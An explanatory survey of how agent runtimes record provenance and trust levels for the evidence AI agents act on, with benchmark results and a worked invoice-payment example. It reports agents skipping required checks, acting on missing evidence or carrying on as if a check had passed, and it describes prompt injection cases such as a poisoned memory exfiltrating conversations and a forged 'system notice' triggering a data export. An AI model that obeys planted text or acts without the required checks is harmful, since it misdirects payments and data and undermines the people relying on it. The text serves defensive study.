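# Provenance, trust levels and admissibility of the evidence AI agents act on

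## What does it mean to govern the evidence an AI agent acts on?

An AI agent is a large language model that can use tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or move money. The model works through a task by calling these functions and reading what they return. Its actions therefore depend on what it has read, which comes from very different sources. A row in the company's own database, a stranger's email and a note the model wrote to itself an hour ago may all affect whether the agent sends a payment.

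Governing the evidence an AI agent acts on means having ordinary software outside the model keep a record of each item of evidence and check that record before carrying out an action. This software, called the agent runtime, builds the model's input and carries out or refuses the model's requests. The checks matter most for consequential actions, which change something outside the conversation, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. The field is young. Most of its systems appear in 2026 preprints that report their developers' own tests, and a few exist only as specifications.

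### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes how the company's coding agent runs. Agents in general follow the same pattern. The runtime assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with named arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. The runtime runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user.

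In this loop, the model only emits requests, and software can intervene before each one is executed. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the moment between a request and its execution the commitment point. They built and tested a controller that chooses at that point between the proposed action and an alternative.

The weak spot is the prompt, which is turned into a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of words) before the model processes it. Items in the sequence carry role labels (in Codex these are system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority), but the user's request and the contents of a file that a command printed still end up in the same sequence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes the result as "a single stream of tokens" in which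 trusted and untrusted parts mix. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses this as a formula. If p is the developer's prompt, d the data and F the model, the model evaluates F(p‖d), where ‖ joins two strings end to end. Joining them does not stop whoever wrote d from putting instructions in it.

The stream contains much more than messages. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a specification with a reference implementation but no measurements, tries to list everything a runtime can expose to a model. The list includes stored memories, installed skills and plugins, files, the clipboard, contact entries, tool descriptions, earlier turns of the conversation and summaries of those turns. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. In an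 early version, Bolin explains, the substitute was a summary written by the model itself, so from then on the model read its own summary instead of the original sources.

### Instructions, authority and evidence

The stream mixes instructions, authority and evidence, which should be kept separate. An instruction is a request for something to happen. Authority is permission to act, and it comes from a user or from the operator who deployed the agent. Evidence is content that someone offers to support an action. For example, a supplier might write in an email, "please send future payments to our new account, as your finance director agreed". The supplier is giving an instruction, claiming the finance director's authority, and offering as evidence a statement that may or may not be true. The supplier itself has no authority over the payer's money.

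OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes part of this separation explicit. It ranks instructions by source, from highest to lowest: the document's own fixed rules, OpenAI's system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and defaults that context can override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages. The model should ignore instructions found there unless a higher level has delegated authority to them.

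Delegation makes this difficult. In one of the document's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page, but an attacker has since altered the page to tell readers to turn off two-factor authentication. The user did delegate authority to that page, but the desired response is for the agent to stop and ask, because the page no longer looks like what the user had in mind.

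These are rules for the model to follow, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect them. OpenAI also reports that training models on tasks where conflicting instructions are ranked by trust makes them more robust to text planted in tool outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats such training as useful but insufficient. It argues that the runtime should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and should enforce policy at the boundary where actions take effect. External content then cannot widen the agent's permissions, however the model interprets it. The paper concedes that enforcing a policy correctly does not show that the policy captures what the user wanted.

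An agent can also have the authority to act without the evidence to justify acting. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an agent that refunds a charge, C2. The refund requires evidence that C2 is a duplicate, that it is currently eligible and that the amount is right. An agent that skips these checks may still issue a permitted refund without error, even though nothing it had read supported the action. Evidence about a different charge does not justify refunding C2, even if the amounts match. Conversely, complete proof that a debt is due does not give an agent permission to pay it.

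The word "used" is also ambiguous, because an item can influence an agent's decision without supporting it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes influence from support. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action but provides no support for it. A log that shows only that the agent read an item before acting is not enough to determine whether the item influenced the action or supported it.

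### Prompt injection and an older rule

Prompt injection is an attack that tries to change what an agent does by planting text in content the agent will read. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker writes into the model's input, from indirect injection, where the text arrives in an email, a web page, a file or a tool result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a real case in which an instruction planted in an untrusted document or website was saved to the "Memories" of the ChatGPT app for macOS. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

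*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the weakness back through earlier flaws that arose when one channel carried both commands and data. The most similar is SQL injection, in which a website pasted a visitor's input into a database query and the database executed parts of that input as commands. Programmers dealt with it by passing the command and the input separately, but no equally settled remedy exists for prompts.

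An attacker can misdirect an agent without giving it an instruction. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice carries the attacker's account number. The agent can follow the user's plan step by step and still send the money to the attacker, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands won't catch this because an account number isn't a command. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the danger lies in what outside text is allowed to determine. If a user asks for a summary of a web page by email, the page may properly supply the content of the message, but it should not determine who receives it.

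Computer security had a principle for this decades before language models. Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model assigns each piece of information a security class and lets it flow only where the ordering of the classes allows. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model orders data by integrity, or trustworthiness, and low-integrity data should not drive operations that need high integrity. In symbols, an operation may use a value v only if τ(v) ≥ τ_min, where τ(v) is the trust level of v and τ_min is the lowest level the operation accepts.

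Applying the principle strictly makes an agent less useful, because much of its useful work consists of acting on things that outsiders sent. Girrens and Wang built an agent that enforces the principle and ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted attacks. The attacks they tried no longer succeeded. But the agent's baseline score for completing tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when they switched on the information-flow checks, mainly because the checks rejected plans that passed low-integrity tool output to more sensitive actions. A single label of "trusted" or "untrusted" is evidently too coarse, which is the practical reason to record more about each item.

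### The evidence record

An evidence item is a piece of content offered to support an action, stored with its metadata. No standard specifies what the metadata should contain (Wang and colleagues list a unified schema among the open problems), but six fields are enough for most of the proposals.

- **Kind**: what sort of thing the item is, such as a system record, a document, a human approval or a model's statement.
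- **Provenance**: where the item came from and what happened to it on the way.
- **Trust level**: the runtime's rank for how far the item's origin may be relied on. Security papers call this an integrity label.
- **Admissible action classes**: the groups of actions, such as reading, drafting, sending or paying, that policy allows the item to support.
- **Fingerprint**: a cryptographic hash of the content, a short value that changes if the content changes.
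- **Lineage**: the recorded links from the item back to the items it was made from.

Existing designs cover different parts of this. PACT, a runtime monitor tested by Fan and colleagues, tags each value with its contributing sources, its trust level and any requirements it has yet to meet. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents after the fact, gives each item an evidence type and a source type, and identifies it by a digest of its content. Evaluation is meant to establish what the agent did, while runtime checks determine what it may do next, but both depend on knowing the type of evidence. In *EIO-Agents*, for example, a tool receipt can prove that an agent acted, while a retrieved document or a user's message cannot.

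The action classes draw on the legal distinction between admissibility and weight. In a jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may consider an item, and the jury decides how much it proves. The judge may exclude a true statement or admit a witness who is lying. For an agent, an item is admissible if policy allows it to support an action of a given class, even though the item may be false. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a proposal for reusing evidence about agents' skills in new settings, makes a similar distinction by recognising that support for a claim need not be sound, independent or decisive. It also keeps a test result available as a possible objection when policy rules it out as positive support, because otherwise someone could use the policy to hide unfavourable results.

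None of the six fields measures whether the evidence is true. For example, a fingerprint can match an invoice exactly even if the invoice is forged. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for signed records of decisions at runtime, states that provenance and integrity checks do not establish that an AI system's output is correct.

### An example: the March invoice

A user asks an agent to pay a supplier's March invoice. The agent searches the company's systems and the mailbox, and five items end up in its context.

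| Item | What it is | What it states | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Supplier record in the company database | The supplier's account is A | Trusted |
| E2 | Emailed invoice | 4,800 is due, payable to account B | External |
| E3 | Purchase and delivery record | The order came to 4,800 | Tool output |
| E4 | The model's own summary | "Bank change confirmed" | External |
| E5 | Finance manager's approval | The manager approves | User |

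From highest to lowest, the four levels are trusted, user, tool output and external. Fan and colleagues use the same order. The levels rank evidence by origin, so a rank doesn't guarantee that the evidence is right or wrong. E1 could be out of date, because suppliers do change banks, and E2 could be genuine. Putting all evidence in a single order is also a simplification. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between commercial agents, grades evidence in six classes. It deliberately doesn't rank two of them, a witness's signature and a third party's receipt, against each other, because they rest on different grounds for trust.

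E4 is at the bottom, even though it came from inside the system, because the model wrote it after reading E2. Yan and colleagues treat anything an agent produces after reading outside content as external too, under a rule about how trust passes from sources to what is made from them. *RAILS* also puts an agent's unverified report on its own work in the lowest class. Its example, "Issue resolved, no breaking changes", is similar to "bank change confirmed".

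For E2, the runtime's record might look like this.

| Field | Value for E2 |
|---|---|
| Kind | Document (a supplier's invoice) |
| Provenance | Sent from outside the company; the mail tool fetched it from the accounts mailbox |
| Trust level | External |
| Admissible action classes | Reading, drafting |
| Fingerprint | SHA-256 hash of the email as received |
| Lineage | No earlier items on record; E4 links back to E2 |

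The runtime fills in these fields, and the email's text does not affect them, so an invoice marked "VERIFIED" is still an external document. Under this policy, the agent may read E2 and use it to draft a query to the supplier about the new account, but E2 cannot by itself support a payment. E2 stays in view because its account number contradicts the one in E1, and someone should notice the discrepancy.

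The items are consistent on the amount but conflict on the account. E4 would resolve the conflict if the runtime accepted its content as true. E5 records that a manager with authority approved something, and it matters a good deal whether the manager was looking at account A or account B. Whether the runtime should release the payment, and to which account, depends on the rule it uses to match evidence to a tool call's arguments.

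## Do agents check their evidence before they act?

In experiments from 2026, agents often acted before looking up what the action required, although they usually acted correctly once they had looked it up. A model handling the March invoice can read all five items, notice that the account numbers conflict and look for something that settles the matter. Because models did not check dependably in the experiments, the runtime still has something to add, even though leaving the whole decision to the model would be simpler.

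### Correct results without the checks

Developers usually test an agent by comparing the database after a run with the one a correct run would produce. This comparison cannot detect what *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls a near miss, where the agent skips a check that policy requires and gets the right result by luck. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says he booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and some agents cancelled without looking up the booking date. If the customer was telling the truth, the final database is correct. In another scenario, almost every agent priced a clinic appointment using the customer's own statement that she was a Gold member, so a customer who lied would have got the same discount.

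Researchers at IBM counted near misses with ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into guard code for each kind of call that changes the system's state. For every such call in a finished run, they executed the guard code, noted what it had to look up, and searched earlier in the run for a lookup that supplied the same information. If they found none, they counted a near miss. Six models each attempted 50 airline service tasks four times. In 8 to 17% of the runs that changed the system's state, the agent skipped a required check but still reached the correct end state.

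These percentages are less certain than they look. The check agents skipped most often, on a flight's status, used a tool the researchers had added to the benchmark. The count also depends on the code that searches each run. One model's code agreed perfectly with a researcher's annotations of about 400 runs, but most of the near misses flagged by another model's code were false alarms. The tasks have had problems too. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a later release of the benchmark changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, although Rabinovich and colleagues were already using a corrected edition.

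Later audits of individual calls found the same thing. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a plain agent had skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of the state-changing calls in its successful airline runs, and before 47.6% in a retail setting. Guiding the agent through the whole workflow lowered the rates only to 15.6% and 34.7%. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, replayed its rules over past runs. Its rule requiring confirmation before a booking would have refused five of the six booking calls in airline runs that passed. Six calls are very few, and a rule can be too strict, but these results suggest that a run can pass even when the agent skipped a required check.

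### Evidence about the right thing

A lookup supports an action only if it concerns the thing the agent acts on. In the refund example from *From Evidence to Action*, a record that charge C1 was for $49.99 proves nothing about charge C2. Evidence must also match the current state, so an old record that C2 was refundable does not show that it is refundable now. In the March invoice case, the finance manager's approval supports a payment only to the account the manager was looking at.

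The same rule applies to the results of earlier actions. If a refund returns the identifier R42 and the agent must then notify the customer, the notice must include R42, not the identifier of another refund.

The paper's benchmark, SafeActBench, released in October 2026, tests whether agents respect these links. It keeps an evidence ledger of each fact the agent has established, the call it came from, and the entity and state it describes. Each case also lists the facts an action requires, and the agent never sees this list. The action has support only if the agent established every fact on the list before acting. A deterministic program replays the run and checks this, along with the tool, target and arguments of each call. The program does not read the model's reasoning, so it can show what evidence the agent had but not which evidence the agent relied on.

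The benchmark has 656 simulated cases in six domains: customer service, engineering, legal and financial work, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare. The five models tested were GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model ran in two agent runtimes, which the paper calls harnesses. One was associated with the model's own family, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the other was built on the Inspect AI framework and shared by all five. Each of the ten model-harness pairs attempted every case three times.

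| Protocol | Cases | What counts as success | Range across the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static judgement | 86 | Correctly allowing, blocking or deferring a proposed action | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigated non-action | 175 | Finishing the required investigation, then not acting | 34.3–72.6% |
| Single action | 131 | Establishing all the evidence, then taking one correct action | 31.3–61.1% |
| Linear workflow | 132 | Doing this for a chain of actions that use earlier results | 12.1–65.2% |
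| Branching workflow | 132 | Doing this where some actions depend on several others | 34.1–65.9% |

The best combination of model and runtime overall, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, succeeded in 67.2% of cases. GLM-5.2 in its own runtime, ZCode, tied for the top score on static judgement (97.7%) but scored only 32.1% on single actions.

Differences between the cases could explain part of that gap, so the researchers gave three of the pairs the same 100 single-action cases in both forms. When the agents were given a complete set of evidence and a proposed action, they judged 95 to 99% of cases correctly. When they had to gather the evidence and build the action themselves, they succeeded in 28 to 52%. A further control supplied the proposed action in both forms and scored only the decision, whether or not the agent had finished investigating. In this control, the static form's lead shrank to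 between 5 and 22 points in seven of the eight pairs with enough data, and one pair did better in the interactive form. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from the extra work and stricter scoring, and less from poor judgement about evidence the agents already have.

Strict scoring is fair only if the required facts are necessary. Two annotators independently worked out the requirements for 120 cases. Before settling their differences, they agreed in 95.8% of the cases on whether the evidence supported the action. In a separate audit of 300 runs, human reviewers overturned five of the program's verdicts. The program also rejected all 50 test runs where the researchers had inserted evidence about the wrong entity or an outdated state. The annotators and reviewers belonged to the research team, so an outside check would still be useful.

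### Where agents go wrong

Most failures on single actions began before the agent acted. When agents tried to act, they did so before completing the required investigation in 37.0 to 66.9% of runs, depending on the pair. When they completed the investigation first, they succeeded in at least 93.2% of runs for nine of the ten pairs, and in 83.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the shared runtime.

However, an agent that has all the evidence it needs can still pass the wrong arguments in a call. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to submit a bibliography. It had read the correct identifier, "cites_filtered_v3", but submitted "cset_filtered_61", and the simulator refused the call.

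Agents also stopped investigating too early in 21.7 to 62.9% of runs where the right course was to investigate and then do nothing. Stopping early is safer than acting early, so a low score on these cases does not measure how often agents behaved unsafely. But an agent that stops without finding out why it should may also stop when the action is justified. One failure can also replace the other. On single actions in ZCode, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of cases and failed to act at all in 1%. In the shared runtime, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%, so its overall failure rate hardly changed.

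In a workflow, an agent that fails to check its evidence may be stopped after some of its actions have taken effect. In one simulated legal case, Claude Opus 5 submitted a compliance report, archived the receipt and created a deadline task, using the right identifiers throughout. The simulator then refused to let it close the filing, the fourth and last step, because it had not read the specific legal rule required for that step. The first three actions had already taken effect.

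### When the evidence is missing

An agent may look for a record, fail to find it and act anyway. To test this, the researchers took 43 single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable in each. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its own runtime. The agents acted less often than when the record was available, by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but they still acted in 66 runs, about half of the total. In 65 of those 66, they had called the tool that should have returned the missing record. The logs don't show whether they had asked for that exact record or noticed that it was absent.

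For 22 of the cases, the researchers also made a version in which a record contradicted the action. The agents' rate of acting fell by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points in these versions, so they do respond to what they read. Warning them that missing evidence does not imply safety had much less effect. The three agents acted in 21, 20 and 21 of the 43 cases with the warning, and in 23, 20 and 23 without it. Adding irrelevant records led the agents to make about one more lookup per run but did not clearly change how often they acted.

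Contrary to what most people would expect, the agents became more cautious when the requester claimed that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. They acted in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases. The claim may have drawn their attention to the gap, but the experiment cannot establish this. This caution is not a reliable defence, because the agents in Rabinovich and colleagues' clinic scenario readily accepted a customer's word about her membership.

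### Evidence that settles nothing

Agents can also have plenty of evidence that doesn't bear on the decision. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. A model could answer with a probability, search the web or decline, and the study treats declining as correct. The models answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when also given two prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of market indicators. Their stated probabilities hardly moved, with the average distance from 50% growing from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

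The models can reject evidence that is visibly about the wrong entity. They answered only 3.5% of the time when the panel clearly belonged to something other than the share in question. They did much worse with false evidence that looked right. In a separate experiment, they answered 24.5% of the time with a sparse panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every figure came from another date.

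Three Claude models account for most of that effect. Of the other nine models, four never answered, three nearly always acted on whatever they saw, and two responded weakly. The study's software could not read most of the output from one of the four that never answered.

The headline figure also depends on what counts as commitment. Aggarwal counts any answer, even one close to 50%, which gives a rate of 54.0% with the full panel. Counting only answers at least 15 points away from 50% lowers the rate to 7.5%. An answer of 52% gives the client very little information, so the experiment mainly shows that the model became more likely to answer, with much less evidence that it became more confident. That still matters if the runtime treats an answer as permission to proceed. The answers also scored worse against actual outcomes than answering 50% every time would have.

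The six open-weight models Aggarwal tested could often tell when they lacked the evidence to answer. Aggarwal asked them how much predictive edge they had on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The best cutoff on their replies separated the two groups with 83.7% accuracy, while the models' own choices were right only 67.9% of the time, or 73.9% excluding web searches. In the main experiment, an instruction to decide first whether the question was answerable cut the answering rate from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%. So a prompt can help when it tells the model to make the relevant check before acting, even though the general warning in SafeActBench had little effect.

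### Would newer models do better?

Agents may well check their evidence before they act. The near-miss study used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 chat, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-oss-120b, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, which are old by the standards of late 2026. SafeActBench used more recent models and still found early action in every pair, but the two studies measure different things, so they cannot establish a trend.

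General capability is not a reliable guide either. When Aggarwal extended the test to cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86.1% of the unanswerable questions with the full panel, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered none. Training aimed at the problem can help. After fine-tuning on 540 synthetic examples, a model with 3 billion parameters either declined to answer or ran a search on all 40 original questions. But a variant trained on slightly fewer examples answered all 48 unanswerable cryptocurrency and weather questions in one run where the output format did not let it reason first. An agent that passes in one format would need retesting in the format its runtime uses.

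### What labels cannot supply

A runtime that labels every item can refuse a refund when the evidence for it is absent, which prevents some of the harm. But if the agent never looked up whether C2 is a duplicate, there is no item to label, and a customer who is owed the money still doesn't get it. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that designers should treat producing evidence as its own kind of action. An agent may have to fetch a missing fact, rearrange what it has so that it can make a comparison, or probe a system to see how it responds. For the March invoice, it could ask the supplier about the new account through a contact already on file.

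*From Evidence to Action* tests two ways to help agents check their evidence before they act. In the first, the agent chose its own queries and the runtime kept the responses in a ledger. Among the four pairs that ran all the interactive cases, success rose by 11.6 points for Qwen3.8-Flash but fell for the other three, including by 9.1 points for Claude Opus 5. In the second, the runtime also collected evidence automatically for workflows and organised it into a graph. Success rose in all ten pairs, although seven of them gained a point or less. GLM-5.2 in ZCode gained the most, and its score on linear workflows rose from 12.1% to 58.0%. Keeping a record of what the agent chose to look up was clearly not enough to raise success consistently, but the two versions differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of automatic collection.

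Better evidence gathering also helps only if the records are sound, and attackers can forge metadata or plant false memories. Another benchmark, EnvTrustBench, tests agents on stale or manipulated observations.

Some failures leave more evidence that the runtime can use to catch them. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long policy documents, found runs in which the agent skipped a check and carried on as if it had passed. In other runs, the agent made the check and retrieved every fact it needed, but ignored the result. In those runs, the evidence against the action is already in the record, and ordinary code can compare it with the action before the call goes through.

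## How are items of evidence classified and given a trust level?

Designs for classifying evidence differ mainly in their purpose. *RAILS* settles transactions between agents after the work is done, so it grades an item by who vouches for it. *EIO-Agents* evaluates agents, so it sorts items by whether they can show what the agent did. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) checks evidence before an action goes ahead and gives each item a numeric score. A runtime deciding whether to pay an invoice needs something from each of these designs.

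### Grading an item by who vouches for it

*RAILS* has six classes.

| Class | What puts an item in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | The acting agent reports it, and nobody has checked | "Issue resolved, no breaking changes" |
| SIGN | The acting agent signed it cryptographically | A code change signed with the agent's key |
| WIT | A third-party witness to the action signed it | A reviewer's signed approval comment |
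| REC | An outside system with no stake in the outcome issued a signed receipt | A build receipt from a hosted testing service |
| ATT | A trusted execution environment, or a similarly hardened machine, attested to it | A test log signed by a test runner in such an environment |
| PROOF | A cryptographic proof shows that the computation was correct | A zero-knowledge proof that private data met a condition |

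A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

The classes form a partial order, so in some pairs neither class outranks the other. In the diagram, a class outranks every class it connects to by a downward path.

```
        PROOF
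          |
         ATT
        /   \
      WIT   REC
        \   /
        SIGN
          |
        SELF
```

No such path connects WIT and REC, because a witness attests that it observed an event, while a receipt records that an outside system processed a transaction.

In one of the paper's worked examples, a user authorises a shopping agent to buy a 100-watt laptop charger for at most $60, and the agent buys a 65-watt charger for $45 from an approved shop. A credential from the payment network (WIT) shows that the user authorised the purchase, and a product specification from the manufacturer or a catalogue (REC) shows that the charger is the wrong one. Neither item is evidence for what the other shows. If either class outranked the other, the system could accept the higher-ranked item in place of the lower-ranked one, and so rely on evidence about the wrong question.

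The paper suggests storing the classes as integers from 0 to 4, with both WIT and REC at 2. Code that only checks whether an item's number is high enough would then accept a witness's signature (WIT) where the parties had asked for a receipt (REC), so the comparison needs a separate rule for that pair.

### The March invoice in these classes

Only one of the five items in the invoice example fits a *RAILS* class without trouble.

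| Item | Closest class | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| E1, supplier record | None | Poorly: the payer owns the database, so it is not an outside system, and the agent did not write the record |
| E2, emailed invoice | None | Poorly: the email is unsigned, and the supplier has a stake in the payment |
| E3, purchase and delivery record | REC, in part | A carrier's signed delivery receipt would qualify, but the company's own purchase order would not |
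| E4, model's summary | SELF | Well |
| E5, finance manager's approval | WIT, if signed | Fairly well, although an approval gives permission and a witness reports a fact |

The classes fit poorly because they mostly grade evidence about work an agent has already done, while E1, E2 and E3 concern the state of the world before the agent acts. The company could run its database query on an attested machine, and the record of that query would reach ATT. But the record would show only that the database returned account A, not that the account is still in use.

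E2 exposes a gap in the classification. In one group of *RAILS* test cases, only an informal, unsigned note reveals the faults. The paper ranks such notes below the required class but doesn't say which class they belong to. An outsider's unsigned document is neither the acting agent's report nor a witness's statement, yet an agent that handles correspondence routinely reads such documents.

The paper classifies a signed approval from the buyer's own engineer as WIT, so E5, a finance manager's signed approval, would probably qualify too. In the paper's example, the approval was genuine and came from the right person, but the engineer hadn't noticed that the agent had added a forbidden software library to the code.

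A company can add its own classes, such as one for its internal systems of record, as long as SELF stays at the bottom and PROOF at the top. It would still have to decide whether its supplier database ranks above, below or level with a bank's signed receipt.

### Sorting items by what they can show

*EIO-Agents* has no ranking of this kind. A piece of evidence either can or cannot witness what the agent did, and the answer depends on its type and its source. Seven of the eleven evidence types can prove behaviour:

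- a passage from the agent's own output
- a tool receipt
- a fact about a system's state
- a change in that state
- a recorded absence
- a calculation
- a human sign-off

Five of the ten source types can serve as evidence of behaviour: the agent's answers, its tool calls, tool results, the record of system state and human review. User input, retrieved documents, policy text and provenance entries cannot.

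The type and source must also be compatible, and anyone who cites a tool result must cite the call that produced it. Of the 110 possible combinations, 11 can serve as evidence of behaviour on their own, and another 3 can if accompanied by the tool call.

The specification separately records an anchor, which is how precisely a reference points to its material. An exact quotation or a tool receipt can support a proof, but a reference to a whole conversation turn or document only locates the material.

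In one of the reference evaluations, a user's message to a credit-underwriting agent contained a forwarded "system notice" asking for an export to an outside email address, and the agent carried it out. The tool call witnesses the export. The agent also admitted the export in its answer, but the evaluation cites the whole turn rather than the specific passage, so the citation only locates the admission. The user's message is context, because it shows an attempted attack but not that the agent complied.

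Under the same rules, E2 would count as a retrieved document and E5 as a human sign-off. But the rules could not establish whether account B belongs to the supplier, because the table covers only the agent's behaviour. A runtime that controls payments would need a similar table showing which kinds of item can establish a supplier's bank details.

That table would also need a way to represent missing things. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), another evaluation design, has markers for a tool call that never happened or state that does not exist. A marker names what to look for but does not establish that it is absent. An item stating "no bank change on file" does not establish absence by itself either, so it should record which system the agent searched and when.

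### Scoring items one by one

Classes based on origin treat a current document and an outdated one from the same office alike. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues instead score each item on six features: the source's authority, whether the item is current, its signature, whether it has substantive content, whether it refers to policy, and whether something contradicts it. The score is

s(e) = σ(w·φ(e) + b)

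where φ(e) is the list of feature values for item e, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. They fitted the weights to synthetic examples and set the pass mark at 0.76.

The weights below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the company's database signs its responses and the runtime scores E1 before the invoice arrives.

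| Feature | Invented weight | Value for E1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority of the source | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Current | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Valid signature | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Substantive content | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Refers to policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicted | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −3.5 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

σ(2.5) is 0.92, so E1 passes. Now E2 arrives with a different account number. If the runtime marks both items as contradicted, E1's total falls to −0.5 and its score to 0.38, and the runtime rejects it. A stranger could thus disqualify a genuine record by emailing a false one. The payment would go to a person for review, so the money would be safe, but the attacker would have a cheap way to hold up payments.

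A sum also lets one feature make up for another. Suppose that E1 is out of date, but nothing contradicts it and it quotes the payment policy. Its total is 1.5 and its score is 0.82, so it still passes with these weights. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues list freshness as both a feature and an acceptance check, which should prevent this if the check can reject an item by itself.

The runtime uses the score only to decide whether to accept an item as evidence. Each rule lists the types of evidence an action requires, and the runtime needs at least one accepted item of each required type. In symbols, the requirement is met only if, for each required type η, there is an item e with type(e) = η and A(e) = 1, where A(e) = 1 means that the runtime accepted e.

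Suppose a payment requires a supplier record and a finance approval. The agent has a good supplier record and ten delivery notes, each scoring 0.92, but no approval. Neither the notes' total of 9.2 nor their high average makes up for the missing approval, so the approval condition remains false and the payment goes to a person. A single approval scoring 0.80 would meet the condition. Checking each type separately protects against evidence flooding, the paper's term for an attack in which someone submits a large volume of material in the hope that quantity will count.

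### Levels, partial orders and scores

Ordered trust levels are the easiest to check and explain, but they require ranking items that may not be comparable. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) assigns each channel a fixed level, from highest to lowest: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and results from tools and the web. The code in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) nearly reverses this order, with the output of deterministic tools at the top and user input, retrieved text and the model's own output at the bottom.

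Both orders are reasonable because they measure different things. *Composable Trust for Language Models* uses levels to determine which channel has the authority to direct an action, while *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* uses them to reflect which sources need validation before anyone relies on them. For example, a user with the authority to order a payment may still mistype the account number.

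The four levels in the invoice example have the same flaw. They rank the manager's approval (user) above the purchase record (tool output), which is sensible for deciding whether to pay but not for establishing the amount. If the manager remembers 4,600 and the record gives 4,800, the record is the better evidence.

A partial order avoids some of these false comparisons, at the price of more complicated code. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) goes further and asks four separate questions about each entry in an agent's memory:

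- Is the entry part of the current accepted state?
- Did the named source really write it?
- Do its recorded sources satisfy the policy for relying on it?
- Is it an observation, a report attributed to someone else, or a hypothesis?

This suits E4 much better than a single rank does. The summary is in the agent's memory and the model did write it, but its sources are too weak to support a payment. The runtime should also store it as an attributed report, such as "the invoice states a new account", because "bank change confirmed" reads like an observation.

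Scores can separate good and bad items from one source, but people tend to read too much into them. On synthetic test data, the *VeriWeave Govern* score ranked a good item above a bad one about 98% of the time. However, its average calibration error was about 23 percentage points, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the item is sound. The paper uses the score only to accept or reject items. Much of the screening then depends on the required evidence types, and a company could keep those while replacing the fitted score with a short list of fixed checks.

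### Trusting the source or judging the item

A trust level based only on an item's source is easy to assign, and nothing written in the item can change it. It stops being useful when trustworthy and untrustworthy material come from the same source. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a system for agents built into web browsers, labels each tool green, yellow or red based on its origin and behaviour. A tool without a legitimate origin is red, regardless of its self-description. But every tool that registers successfully receives a valid credential, so the origin check cannot catch an attacker who operates from the same origin as legitimate tools. Assigning trust by source has much the same weakness for a company mailbox, which receives both genuine and forged invoices.

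Judging each item can catch some of these cases, but an attacker may have written the content being judged. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues consider an attack called citation laundering, in which a low-authority document uses policy-like language to look official. Policy language is also one of the features in their score, so an attacker can use it to try to raise a document's score. They rely on the scores for authority and substance to counter this attack.

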